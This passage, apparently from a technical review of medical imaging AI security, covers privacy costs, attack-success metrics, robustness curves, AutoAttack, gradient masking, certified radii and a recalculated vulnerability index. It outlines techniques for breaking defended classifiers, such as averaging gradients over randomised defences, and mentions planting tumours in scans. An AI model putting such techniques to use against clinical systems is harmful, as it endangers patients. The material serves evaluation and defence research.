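The usual privacy guarantee covers a single record, so it is weaker for patients with several records. EMBED has about 19 mammograms per woman, so a privacy budget of 1 per image could amount to about 19 for a typical woman. In Knolle and colleagues' tests, stronger protection made the attack less successful for all patients. But at ε = 1, some patients' scores still exceeded the limit implied by the record-level guarantee. The team recommends a guarantee that covers all of a patient's records together.

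### What the protection costs

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The role of self-supervised pretraining in differentially private medical image analysis*, measured the cost on five chest X-ray datasets. They compared three starting points for private training. One network had learned from labelled chest X-rays, in this case MIMIC-CXR. Another, DINOv3, had learned from everyday images without labels, which is called self-supervised pretraining. The last had learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled everyday photographs. The table gives AUCs for ordinary training and for private training with ε below 1:

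| Dataset | No privacy | Private, from chest X-rays | Private, from DINOv3 | Private, from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.928 | 0.894 | 0.795 | 0.714 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.777 | 0.744 | 0.631 | 0.610 |
| PadChest | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.756 | 0.745 |
| CheXpert | 0.823 | 0.771 | 0.692 | 0.680 |
| UKA-CXR | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.791 | 0.741 |

Models with self-supervised pretraining lost 0.10 to 0.15 in AUC, less than those pretrained on ImageNet. Models pretrained on chest X-rays lost 0.03 to 0.06. The paper's text gives the loss for chest X-ray pretraining as only about 0.015 to 0.030 on PadChest, CheXpert and UKA-CXR, but its results table shows losses of 0.035 to 0.056 on those three datasets across all the privacy budgets.

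On PadChest, average sensitivity fell from 84.1% to 76.9% when the model was initialized with chest X-ray weights, and to 71.6% when it was initialized with DINOv3. A hospital would notice either drop in daily use.

Weakening privacy by raising ε to between 3 and 10 recovered little of the loss. It improved the DINOv3 models by only 0.01 to 0.03, so a developer who accepts the loss from private training might as well choose a strict privacy budget. Part of the measured loss may have another cause, because the team trained the ordinary models, but not the private ones, on randomly flipped and rotated copies of the images.

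The best starting point, a network trained on 170,153 MIMIC-CXR images without differential privacy, also leaves the patients in those images outside the guarantee. Training such a network requires a large public collection of labelled images, which many specialties lack. Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic about performance and cite other research in which strong guarantees barely reduced it. But Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues protected single images, and protecting whole patients would probably reduce performance more.

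The team compared sensitivity in patients under 40, from 40 to 70 and over 70. On PadChest, the largest gap between age groups was 0.1 percentage points without differential privacy. With it, the gap was 14 to 20 points when training started from DINOv3, but under 1 point when it started from a model pretrained on chest X-rays. The DINOv3 result contradicts the paper's statement that differential privacy doesn't create age gaps where none existed. On UKA-CXR, differential privacy slightly narrowed the age gap with DINOv3.

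Gaps between men and women were mostly small, but on VinDr-CXR the sensitivity gap rose from 0.2 to 10 points with DINOv3 at a mid-range privacy budget. The gaps are absolute differences, so they don't show which group lost more. A hospital would have to check this on its own patients.

This study did not measure how differential privacy affects patients with rare diseases. A model learns about a rare disease from only a few records, and differential privacy limits how much it can learn from each. The patients most exposed to membership inference could therefore also be those for whom a model trained with differential privacy is least accurate.

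## How attack success and robustness are measured

For models that choose from a fixed list of diagnoses, researchers count wrong answers and measure how much the attacker changed the input. They define these quantities in different ways, so two attacks with a reported success rate of 40% can be very different. For membership inference, they measure the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Free-text answers need graded harm scores.

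### Accuracy under attack and robust accuracy

Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x, y for the correct answer and N for the number of inputs in the test. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An attack A turns each x into an altered input A(x), and the accuracy under that attack is

Acc(A) = (1/N) Σ 1[ f(A(x<sub>i</sub>)) = y<sub>i</sub> ]

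This tells how often the model is right against one particular attack. Robust accuracy counts an input only if the model is right for every change δ within the budget:

RA(ε) = (1/N) Σ 1[ f(x<sub>i</sub> + δ) = y<sub>i</sub> for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Robust accuracy is how often the model would be right against the best possible attacker with a given perturbation budget. Nobody can calculate it by trying every allowed change. If each of the 50,176 pixels in a small greyscale X-ray can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, the number of possible images has almost 24,000 digits.

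Researchers estimate robustness by running attacks. If an attack fools the model on an image, the model isn't robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove robustness because a better one might succeed. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, explains that accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mathematical proofs give lower bounds, but these are often far too low.

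### What counts as a success

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) measure its success only on inputs that the model originally got right:

ASR = Σ 1[ f(x<sub>i</sub>) = y<sub>i</sub> and f(A(x<sub>i</sub>)) ≠ y<sub>i</sub> ] / Σ 1[ f(x<sub>i</sub>) = y<sub>i</sub> ]

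This tells how often the attacker can spoil a correct answer. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong answer t, such as "no finding" for a patient with a collapsed lung. Its success rate over N attempts is

ASR<sub>targeted</sub> = (1/N) Σ 1[ f(A(x<sub>i</sub>)) = t<sub>i</sub> ]

Other researchers divide untargeted successes by all inputs and count every wrong answer after the attack. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark for face recognition, does this. The model's ordinary mistakes then count as successes for the attacker. In this invented example, an attack changes one in five correct answers from each of two models:

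| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack, out of 100 | 95 | 70 |
| Correct answers that the attack changed | 19 | 14 |
| Wrong before and after the attack | 5 | 30 |
| Success rate, originally correct inputs only | 20% | 20% |
| Success rate, all inputs | 24% | 44% |

If the success rate counts all inputs, Model B looks nearly twice as vulnerable as Model A, but only because it is less accurate on unaltered inputs. An "attack" that changed nothing would have a success rate of 5% on Model A and 30% on Model B, since the models already get those shares of inputs wrong. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the success rate equals one minus robust accuracy if the model makes no errors on unaltered inputs, a condition no medical model meets. The Post-Attack Vulnerability Index (PAVI), proposed for healthcare, also adjusts for original accuracy.

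When an X-ray shows several diseases, evaluators must also decide how many of them the classifier must get wrong for an attack to count as successful. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) aims to make the classifier wrong about every disease the patient has. By that standard, an attack that hides two of a patient's three diseases fails, although it could cause serious harm.

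For a backdoor, researchers pair success on triggered inputs with the drop in clean accuracy, because a backdoor is dangerous only if it works and nobody notices it. With T(x) for an input with the trigger added and t for the attacker's chosen answer, as before,

triggered success = share of inputs with y ≠ t for which f(T(x)) = t

The condition y ≠ t matters because it excludes patients whose true label is already the attacker's target. In the invented example from the first section, 900 of 1,000 patients were healthy and the X-ray model cleared 825. If the attacker's target is "healthy", this model has a triggered success of 82.5% across all 1,000 patients, even without a backdoor, but 15% across the 100 diseased patients.

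### The size and visibility of a change

The perturbation budget depends on how researchers measure distance. Here, δ<sub>i</sub> is the change to pixel i, n is the number of pixel values and M is the full brightness range.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ distance | max \|δ<sub>i</sub>\| | How far did the most altered pixel move? |
| L2 distance | √(δ<sub>1</sub>² + … + δ<sub>n</sub>²) | How large is the change over the whole image? |
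| Smallest successful perturbation | min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y | How little must an attacker change? |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 10 log<sub>10</sub>(M² / MSE), in decibels | How faint is the change compared with the brightest possible signal? |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Below | Do small areas keep their brightness, contrast and pattern? |

MSE is the mean squared error, which equals the squared L2 distance divided by n. A higher PSNR means a fainter change. SSIM compares small windows of the two images. With μ for the average brightness in a window, σ² for its variance, σ<sub>xx′</sub> for the covariance between the two windows, and two small constants that prevent division by zero,

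SSIM(x, x′) = (2μ<sub>x</sub>μ<sub>x′</sub> + c<sub>1</sub>)(2σ<sub>xx′</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>) / [(μ<sub>x</sub>² + μ<sub>x′</sub>² + c<sub>1</sub>)(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>x′</sub>² + c<sub>2</sub>)]

The software averages this over the image, and identical images score 1.

PSNR, like a limit on the average change, understates the seriousness of a planted tumour. Suppose an attacker plants one in a CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels by changing a 16 by 16 square by 30% of the brightness range. The PSNR is then 40.6 decibels. Changing every pixel by four grey levels out of 255, which most people wouldn't notice, gives 36.1 decibels. A higher PSNR means less distortion, so the planted tumour counts as the smaller change.

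Researchers sometimes add measures based on neural networks. For the chest X-ray attack that follows text instructions, they report LPIPS, which compares how a network's inner layers respond to two images, and FID, which compares whole collections of images. These scores are better indicators of whether an image looks real, but they can't replace a radiologist's judgment.

### A robustness curve for a chest X-ray model

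A result at a single budget can mislead, so a robustness curve plots accuracy across a range of budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) argues that this curve should be the main tool for evaluating robustness.

A researcher can plot robust accuracy against perturbation budget by finding the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image. Suppose the values for five images are 0 (the model already misclassifies it), 0.004, 0.010, 0.030 and 0.090. At a budget of 0.02, an attacker can fool the model on two of the four images it originally got right, so robust accuracy is 2 out of 5, or 40%. The median of 0.010 summarises the curve in one number. An attack rarely finds the true minimum, so the measured curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

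In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (May 2026) measured a curve with FGSM, the single-step attack, at 14 budgets from about 0.021 to 0.3. They took a DenseNet-121 pre-trained on everyday photographs, trained it further on 600 chest X-rays, and tested it on 150 others: 50 from patients with COVID-19, 50 from patients with other pneumonia and 50 normal. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33.3% of the time.

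| ε | Correct out of 150 | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 134 | 89.3% | 83.4% to 93.3% (recalculated) |
| 0.021 | 93 | 62.0% | 54.2% to 69.8% |
| 0.043 | 96 | 64.0% | 56.3% to 71.7% |
| 0.107 | 78 | 52.0% | 44.0% to 60.0% |
| 0.150 | 65 | 43.3% | 35.4% to 51.3% |
| 0.214 | 57 | 38.0% | 30.2% to 45.8% |
| 0.300 | 52 | 34.7% | 27.1% to 42.3% |

The paper prints the first interval as 89.3% to 89.3%, as if 150 images had settled the matter exactly. It describes the intervals as Wilson intervals, which are slightly lopsided, but the printed ones are symmetric and match the simpler formula

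p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

At ε = 0.021, the Wilson interval would be 54.0% to 69.4%, so the slip changes little.

The intervals at ε = 0 and ε = 0.021 are far apart, so the 27-point loss isn't due to chance in which X-rays Gabriel and Yusuf picked. At 0.150, the model still did better than guessing against this attack. At 0.214 and 0.300, the intervals include 33.3%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so 150 images are too few to tell whether the model did better. Gabriel and Yusuf describe the result at 0.107 as "near random chance", but its interval starts at 44%.

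These intervals account only for random variation in which images were chosen. A stronger attack might have fooled the model more often, so the audit supports only an upper bound. At ε = 0.021, robust accuracy on similar X-rays is probably below 70% and could be zero.

The curve suggests that FGSM missed many adversarial examples. Accuracy rises from 62% to 64% when the budget doubles from 0.021 to 0.043, although Gabriel and Yusuf describe the decline as monotonic. Robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because an attacker who may change pixels by 0.043 can also submit the images from the 0.021 attack. Robust accuracy at 0.043 on these 150 X-rays is therefore at most 62%. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full budget in one step, so it can overshoot a smaller change that would have worked.

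Accuracy also levels off near 33%, whereas a strong attack would make nearly every answer wrong. The 20-step PGD attack by Finlayson's team reduced a different chest X-ray model's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.02. In their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone, because its inventors never intended it as a strong attack.

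The perturbation size on the horizontal axis is also uncertain. Gabriel and Yusuf describe ε = 0.021 as 2.1% of the brightness range, or about five grey levels, but they rescaled the pixel values before giving them to the network. If the attack software applied ε to the rescaled values, 0.021 corresponds to only about one grey level. In either case, a stronger attack would probably have done far more damage, since PGD reduced Ma's chest X-ray model to 0% accuracy at one grey level.

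Gabriel and Yusuf argue that scanner differences and image compression cause changes similar in size to an attack's, so hospitals' models may already be operating in the "adversarial danger zone". The size of a change is weak evidence for this, because an attacker sets the direction of each pixel's change to maximise the model's error and compression doesn't. When Bortsova's team shuffled an attack's changes at random among the pixels, the attack's effect almost disappeared.

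The success rate at ε = 0.021 depends on the definition, as in the invented example. It is 38.0% if all 57 wrong answers count. Among the 134 originally correct answers, it is at least 30.6%, and exactly 30.6% if all 16 original mistakes stayed wrong. Neither figure measures how well an attacker could get sick people sent home. Of the 50 COVID-19 patients, the model labelled 13 as having another pneumonia and only one as normal. A targeted attack that tried to get sick patients labelled as normal would measure that threat properly.

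### Does visible damage predict success?

*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, published in April 2026, argues that an attack's success has almost nothing to do with how much it distorts the image. The team tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on images of tissue, skin, retinas and chests. They ran seven attacks at perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They tested the attacks built on each network against every network in the same group, for 3,500 configurations in total.

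They then calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship:

| Success rate compared with | Transformers | Convolutional networks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.05 | −0.17 | −0.11 |
| PSNR | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| L2 distance | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The team concluded that success and distortion are "decoupled", and that this is probably a fundamental property of the measures. In the chest X-ray audit, however, ε and the error rate have a correlation of 0.96 across the eight attack budgets in the main table. This result covers only one model and one attack, but it shows that decoupling isn't a general rule.

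The design of the April study offers two simpler explanations. The networks had learned to name objects in everyday photographs, and the team did not train them on the medical images before the test, so they had no basis for telling one type of colon tissue from another. If they guessed, they would be wrong about 89% of the time when choosing among nine tissue types, 86% among seven skin diagnoses and 80% among five grades of retinal disease. The team also counted every wrong answer as a successful attack and did not report accuracy on unaltered images, so readers cannot tell how many errors the attacks caused.

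The transfer results seem to mostly reflect errors the models made before the attack. Attacks built on one network and tested on another had almost the same average success across six related gradient methods, between 80.5% and 81.4%, although some of these methods are designed to transfer better than others. Attacks built on one transformer succeeded on 100% of chest X-rays with the other transformers, but the rate would also be 100% if those transformers had misclassified every X-ray before the attack.

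The other explanation is that white-box attacks on transformers already succeeded at least 99.5% of the time at the smallest budget, so stronger attacks could hardly do better. Properly trained models could have shown the same pattern, because Ma's medical models already had no robustness at half that budget.

Either explanation produces a flat curve, and the curves were very flat. As the budget grew 16-fold, white-box success on convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%, and transfer success between 75.5% and 79.0%. Because the budget largely determines SSIM, PSNR and L2 distance, if success doesn't respond to the budget, its correlation with all three will be close to zero, whatever the true relationship is at smaller budgets. Having many configurations adds little evidence, because those with different targets share the same attacked images, so the 3,500 success rates correspond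 to at most 980 separate distortion measurements.

Two other results follow from the study's design. The team found a perfect inverse rank correlation between PSNR and L2 distance, but for images of the same size, PSNR is calculated directly from L2 distance. An attack combining several networks transferred best, with 92.3% success, but it apparently used gradients from every network in the group, including the target, so it wasn't a black-box attack.

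The study's advice to report both success and visibility is still good, because two attacks with the same success rate can look very different, as the square-edged and smooth attacks on heart traces do. To test the stronger claim, researchers would need to train the networks on the medical images, attack only images that the networks classify correctly, and add perturbation budgets well below 2/255, where success can still vary.

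### AutoAttack

Researchers who test their own defence can choose the attack and its settings, and they may stop tuning it once the defence looks good. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, tried to remove that freedom. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with the ordinary loss.** This version of PGD starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.
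- **APGD with a rescaled loss.** This aims at up to nine wrong answers in turn and uses a loss that doesn't depend on how confident the model is.
- **FAB.** This looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- **Square Attack.** This makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's scores, not its gradients.

AutoAttack counts a model as fooled on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models with defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

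Their results for two models of small everyday photographs, attacked with budgets of about eight grey levels, illustrate the value of combining attacks:

| Accuracy | Madry's adversarial training | A defence by Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.1% | 79.3% |
| APGD, ordinary loss | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| APGD, rescaled loss | 44.3% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 20.4% |
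| All four combined | 44.0% | 18.5% |
| Figure in the original paper | 47.0% | 52.4% |

The FAB attack did not fool Xiao's model on any image, so a researcher who used only FAB would have concluded that the defence was perfect. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, fooled the model on more images than any of the gradient-based attacks. The model's accuracy against all the attacks combined was even lower than against Square Attack alone, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

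AutoAttack doesn't fit every medical model. One of its four attacks uses a rescaled loss, which divides the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. This loss needs at least three scores, and the targeted version that AutoAttack uses needs four, but a model that chooses between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" has only two. Mouton and colleagues used AutoAttack on such a chest X-ray model, so they presumably omitted or changed this attack. A paper that reports AutoAttack results for a two-answer model should specify which attacks it ran, because the attack with the rescaled loss was the most reliable of the four in Croce and Hein's tests.

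Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. It makes cheating harder, but its settings were fixed before anyone designed the next defence.

### Signs of a faulty test

A defence can stop an attack from finding adversarial examples without removing any of them. In the four-region X-ray model from the FGSM example, multiplying all the weights and the subtracted 1.6 by 100 changes no decisions, because each total z keeps its sign. For the original image, z rises from 0.4 to 40, and the score p is so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the weights, so it becomes zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The model still misclassifies the earlier altered image, whose z is now −10, and clears a diseased patient.

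Researchers call this gradient masking. Croce and Hein saw it in a defended model whose accuracy was 79.7% against APGD with the ordinary loss but 40.2% against the full AutoAttack. Dividing the model's internal scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, made ordinary PGD much more effective.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs that a test has this problem:

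| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The many-step attack is probably stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| Unlimited changes don't reach 100% success | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| Random noise finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses | The gradient isn't pointing anywhere useful |
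| A larger budget doesn't raise success | The larger budget allows every smaller change |

If random noise finds errors as easily as an optimised attack, that is an especially strong sign that the optimisation isn't working or that the model was making those errors anyway, because random search is so inefficient. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion. They suggest trying at least 10,000 random patterns per image.

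The budget sign appears in both 2026 medical studies, at budgets between 0.021 and 0.043 in the audit and across almost the whole range in the April study. Neither study reports a control with random noise of the same size, which would have taken little compute. In the April study, this control would also have shown how often the untrained networks were wrong without a real attack.

A test without any of these signs can still be faulty. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had started to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more active check, in which the tester plants adversarial examples in the defended model and then runs the attack. If the attack can't find the planted examples, its failure to find others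 is weak evidence that the model is robust.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, which someone attacking a real product could also study first. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any evaluation. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference, all of which claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly while staying within the perturbation budgets the defences claimed to withstand.

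Two techniques are widely useful for attacking defended models. The first applies when a defence cleans the image with a step that has no usable gradient. If the cleaned image is almost the same as the original, the attacker runs the cleaning step normally but ignores it when calculating the gradient. The second applies when a defence changes the image at random before each prediction. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws to find a change that works for most of them.

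One of the defences Gabriel and Yusuf tested for their chest X-ray model took a majority vote over five randomly flipped or shifted copies of each X-ray. It raised accuracy on attacked images from 61.3% to 72.7%, but the test was non-adaptive, meaning that the attack targeted the model without the vote. An attacker who knew about the vote would average the gradient over flips and shifts, which might remove some or all of the 11-point gain.

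The other defence blurred the images, and accuracy fell to 34.7%. Gabriel and Yusuf conclude that blurring destroys details the model needs. That is plausible, but they give no accuracy for blurred images without an attack, so blurring alone might have caused the errors. They also write that all three defences failed, including a brief round of adversarial training, but their results table covers only two.

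*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) proposes evaluating defences that detect attacks by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of altered images that the detector misses. If an attack fools the model on 90% of images and the detector misses 10%, the success rate under detection is 9%. This makes sense for hospitals, which could send suspicious images to a radiologist. But the miss rate must be measured on attacks designed to avoid the detector, and an attacker might accept a lower rate of fooling the model in return for fewer detections.

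Researchers often test their own defences with adaptive attacks that are too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke thirteen defences whose inventors had already run adaptive tests. The team read each paper for possible weaknesses and built an attack around them, which a fixed program can't do. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found very little robustness in a promising defence, and warned that adaptive tests can also contain bugs.

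### Certified radius

A model that withstands every attack tried may still fail against another. A certificate proves that no change to the input below a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the model's answer. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) explains that this radius is a lower bound, so the smallest change that would alter the answer may be larger.

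The most common method for large networks is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee. It builds a new classifier g from an existing one, f. To classify an X-ray, g makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, asks f to read them all and returns the most common answer. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out the procedure for the certificate:

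1. Classify a small number of noisy copies to find the likely winner, say "disease".
2. Classify a larger, fresh set of noisy copies and count how often f answers "disease".
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound, p<sub>A</sub>, on the true share of "disease" answers.
4. If p<sub>A</sub> is one half or less, give no answer. Otherwise return "disease" with the radius

R = σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>)

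where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

An attacker who shifts the X-ray by an L2 distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The formula comes from the worst case, in which the images that f classifies as diseased end at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The share of noisy copies classified as diseased then falls from p<sub>A</sub> to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>).

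Suppose σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and f returns "disease" for all of 1,000 noisy copies. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.993, which gives an R of 0.62. If f returned "disease" for all of 100,000 copies, R would be 0.95, so a hundred times as much computing extends the radius by about half.

The usual summary is certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues achieved 49% at r = 0.5 on a large collection of everyday photographs.

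A radius of 0.5 is an L2 distance, so it can't be compared directly with a pixel budget of 0.02. In an image with 150,528 values, changing every value by one grey level out of 255 gives an L2 distance of 1.52, about three times that radius. Ma's team needed only one grey level to defeat medical models, so a certificate of this size would not rule out their attack, much less one that plants a tumour in the image.

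The noise is another problem for medicine because a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, is enough to hide a faint nodule or the fine texture of a tissue sample. Less noise preserves more detail but shrinks the radius in proportion. Adversarial training involves much the same trade-off, since in Mouton's experiment, fragile patterns carried real diagnostic information.

*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies smoothing to segmentation programs, which outline structures in medical images by classifying every pixel. According to *CalCErt* (2026), researchers have combined smoothing with diffusion models for this task. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can clean each noisy copy before the segmentation program processes it. That should allow a larger radius for the same accuracy, provided the cleaning doesn't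 erase a small lesion or add a false one. Certifying every pixel also creates more chances for error. At 99.9% confidence per pixel, an image of 50,176 pixels could contain about 50 false certificates, so the procedure has to use a higher confidence level for each pixel.

An attack that leaves a diagnosis unchanged could still alter the model's confidence score and mislead clinicians who rely on it. A model that reports 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. *CalCErt* (October 2026) extends certificates to this property, which it describes as previously unexplored in medical imaging.

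Carlini and colleagues point out that certificates for a test set prove nothing about other images. With smoothing, a hospital could certify each new X-ray as it arrives, which would take a thousand or more predictions per patient. The certificate would guarantee that small changes to the image can't alter the diagnosis, but the diagnosis could still be wrong, even with a large certified radius.

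## The Post-Attack Vulnerability Index, recalculated

A hospital that has to choose between defences might prefer one number per attack to a set of curves. Brohi and Mastoi (2025), in *AI Under Attack*, propose such a number for healthcare, the Post-Attack Vulnerability Index (PAVI). It expresses the accuracy a model loses under attack as a percentage of the accuracy it had before:

PAVI = (Acc<sub>original</sub> − Acc<sub>attack</sub>) / Acc<sub>original</sub> × 100

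A model whose accuracy drops from 90% to 45% has a PAVI of 50%, and one whose accuracy doesn't change has a PAVI of 0. The index is one output of the Healthcare AI Vulnerability Assessment Algorithm (HAVA), which also reports each test's accuracy and its confusion matrix, the table that counts right and wrong answers for patients with and without the disease. Brohi and Mastoi printed all four matrices, so anyone can check the index by hand.

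### The procedure

The data are 569 records from the Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer dataset. Each has 30 measurements of cell nuclei, such as radius and texture, taken from digitised images of fine-needle biopsies. The model reads these numbers and never sees an image. Brohi and Mastoi kept the 14 measurements that at least two of three selection methods had picked. HAVA then runs as follows:

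1. Scale the measurements and split the records, with 80% for training and 20% for testing and the same share of cancers in both parts. The test set had 114 cases, 72 benign and 42 malignant.
2. Train a multilayer perceptron, a small network in which every unit passes its output to every unit in the next layer. Training ran for 120 passes over the data. Record the network's accuracy and confusion matrix on the test set.
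3. Alter the test cases with FGSM, the single-step gradient attack, at ε = 0.1, and test again.
4. Flip 10% of the training labels at random, about 45 of 455, retrain the network and test it on the unaltered cases.
5. Add random noise with a variance of 0.05 to the test cases and run the original network on them. The paper calls this an "adversarial evasion attack".
6. Calculate the accuracy, PAVI and confusion matrix for each test.

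### The matrices and the arithmetic

| | Benign, cleared | Benign, flagged | Cancer, missed | Cancer, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70 | 2 | 1 | 41 |
| Gradient | 28 | 44 | 0 | 42 |
| Poisoning | 63 | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Noise | 29 | 43 | 0 | 42 |

The network gave 111 correct answers before any attack and 70 under the gradient attack. It lost 41 of 111, so the PAVI should be 36.9%. The paper prints 38.6%, and the other two values are also too high:

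| | Correct out of 114 | Accuracy | PAVI from the formula | PAVI as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 70 | 61.4% | 36.9% | 38.6% |
| Poisoning | 102 | 89.5% | 8.1% | 10.5% |
| Noise | 71 | 62.3% | 36.0% | 37.7% |

The printed values are the error rates after each attack. For the gradient test, 44 wrong answers out of 114 is an error rate of 0.385965, which matches the paper to six decimal places. The same calculation reproduces the other two values.

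The error rate includes the three mistakes the network was already making, so an attack that did nothing would score 2.6%. This distorts the score most for the mildest attack, poisoning, whose printed value is 30% too high, compared with about 4% for the gradient attack. Brohi and Mastoi suggest a PAVI below 10% as an example of an acceptable level. The printed value for poisoning is above that limit, but the correct value is below it.

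The slip doesn't change the order of the three attacks. When one model faces several attacks, PAVI divides every loss in accuracy by the same original accuracy, so it always ranks the attacks exactly as accuracy does. The original accuracy here was near 100%, so PAVI is also close to the loss in percentage points. The gradient attack lowered accuracy by 36.0 points, and its PAVI is 36.9%. Brohi and Mastoi say that the index puts losses in context in a way plain accuracy cannot. That could be useful for comparing models with different original accuracies, but they tested only one model.

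PAVI is also close to an existing measure, the attack success rate on inputs the model originally got right. But in PAVI, a case the attack happens to correct cancels out one it spoils. That happened here, because in the gradient test the network flagged the one cancer it had missed before the attack.

### Which patients the errors affect

The confusion matrices describe two very different kinds of damage:

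| | Sensitivity | Change | Specificity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.6% | | 97.2% | |
| Gradient | 100% | +2.4 points | 38.9% | −58.3 points |
| Poisoning | 92.9% | −4.8 points | 87.5% | −9.7 points |
| Noise | 100% | +2.4 points | 40.3% | −56.9 points |

The gradient and noise tests produced 44 and 43 errors, respectively. All were false alarms, which in a clinic would mean anxious patients and unnecessary procedures. Poisoning produced only 12 errors, but three of them were missed cancers.

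Which is worse depends on how many false alarms one missed cancer is worth. Call that number w. Poisoning then costs 9 + 3w and the gradient attack costs 44, so poisoning is the worst of the three if

9 + 3w > 44, or w > 11.7

PAVI uses a w of 1, but many oncologists would probably put it above 12, since a missed cancer can be fatal and a false alarm usually leads to another test.

Brohi and Mastoi use the index to recommend adversarial training as the priority, because the gradient attack has the highest value. They suggest that less resource-intensive measures, such as anomaly detection or federated learning, may be enough against poisoning. A hospital that considered one missed cancer as bad as 20 false alarms would instead give priority to defending against poisoning. It might also hesitate to use federated learning, because the central server cannot inspect the records for poisoned data.

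The paper interprets its PAVI results inconsistently. In one passage, it correctly notes that the gradient and noise tests mainly produced false alarms. In another, it illustrates the value of PAVI with a diagnostic system in which a score of 38.60% reflects cancers classified as benign, although the test that produced this score missed no cancers.

Accuracy can make even a useless model look good. A program that called every biopsy benign would be right about 72 of the 114 cases but miss all 42 cancers. Its PAVI relative to the original network would be 39/111, or 35.1%, which is better than the score from either the gradient or the noise test. A program that called every biopsy malignant would miss no cancers but have a worse PAVI of 62.2%. The first program scores better only because benign cases outnumber malignant ones.

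These results don't establish that poisoning makes the network miss more cancers. The number missed rose from one to three out of 42. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 0.4% to 12.3% before the attack and 2.5% to 19.0% after it, so the two ranges largely overlap. Reliably distinguishing true miss rates of 2.4% and 7.1% would take roughly 300 cancers in each test, and the whole dataset has only about 210. Brohi and Mastoi also report only one random choice of labels and one retraining, so a second run with different flipped labels might give a different count, such as one or five.

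### Why the noise result is suspicious

Unlike an optimised attack, the random noise in HAVA takes no account of the network, the patient or the answer an attacker wants, so it tests how the model copes with faulty measurements. That is useful to a hospital, but it doesn't show that the model resists evasion attacks. Oddly, the noise also did almost exactly as much damage as the gradient attack, which usually suggests a fault in the test.

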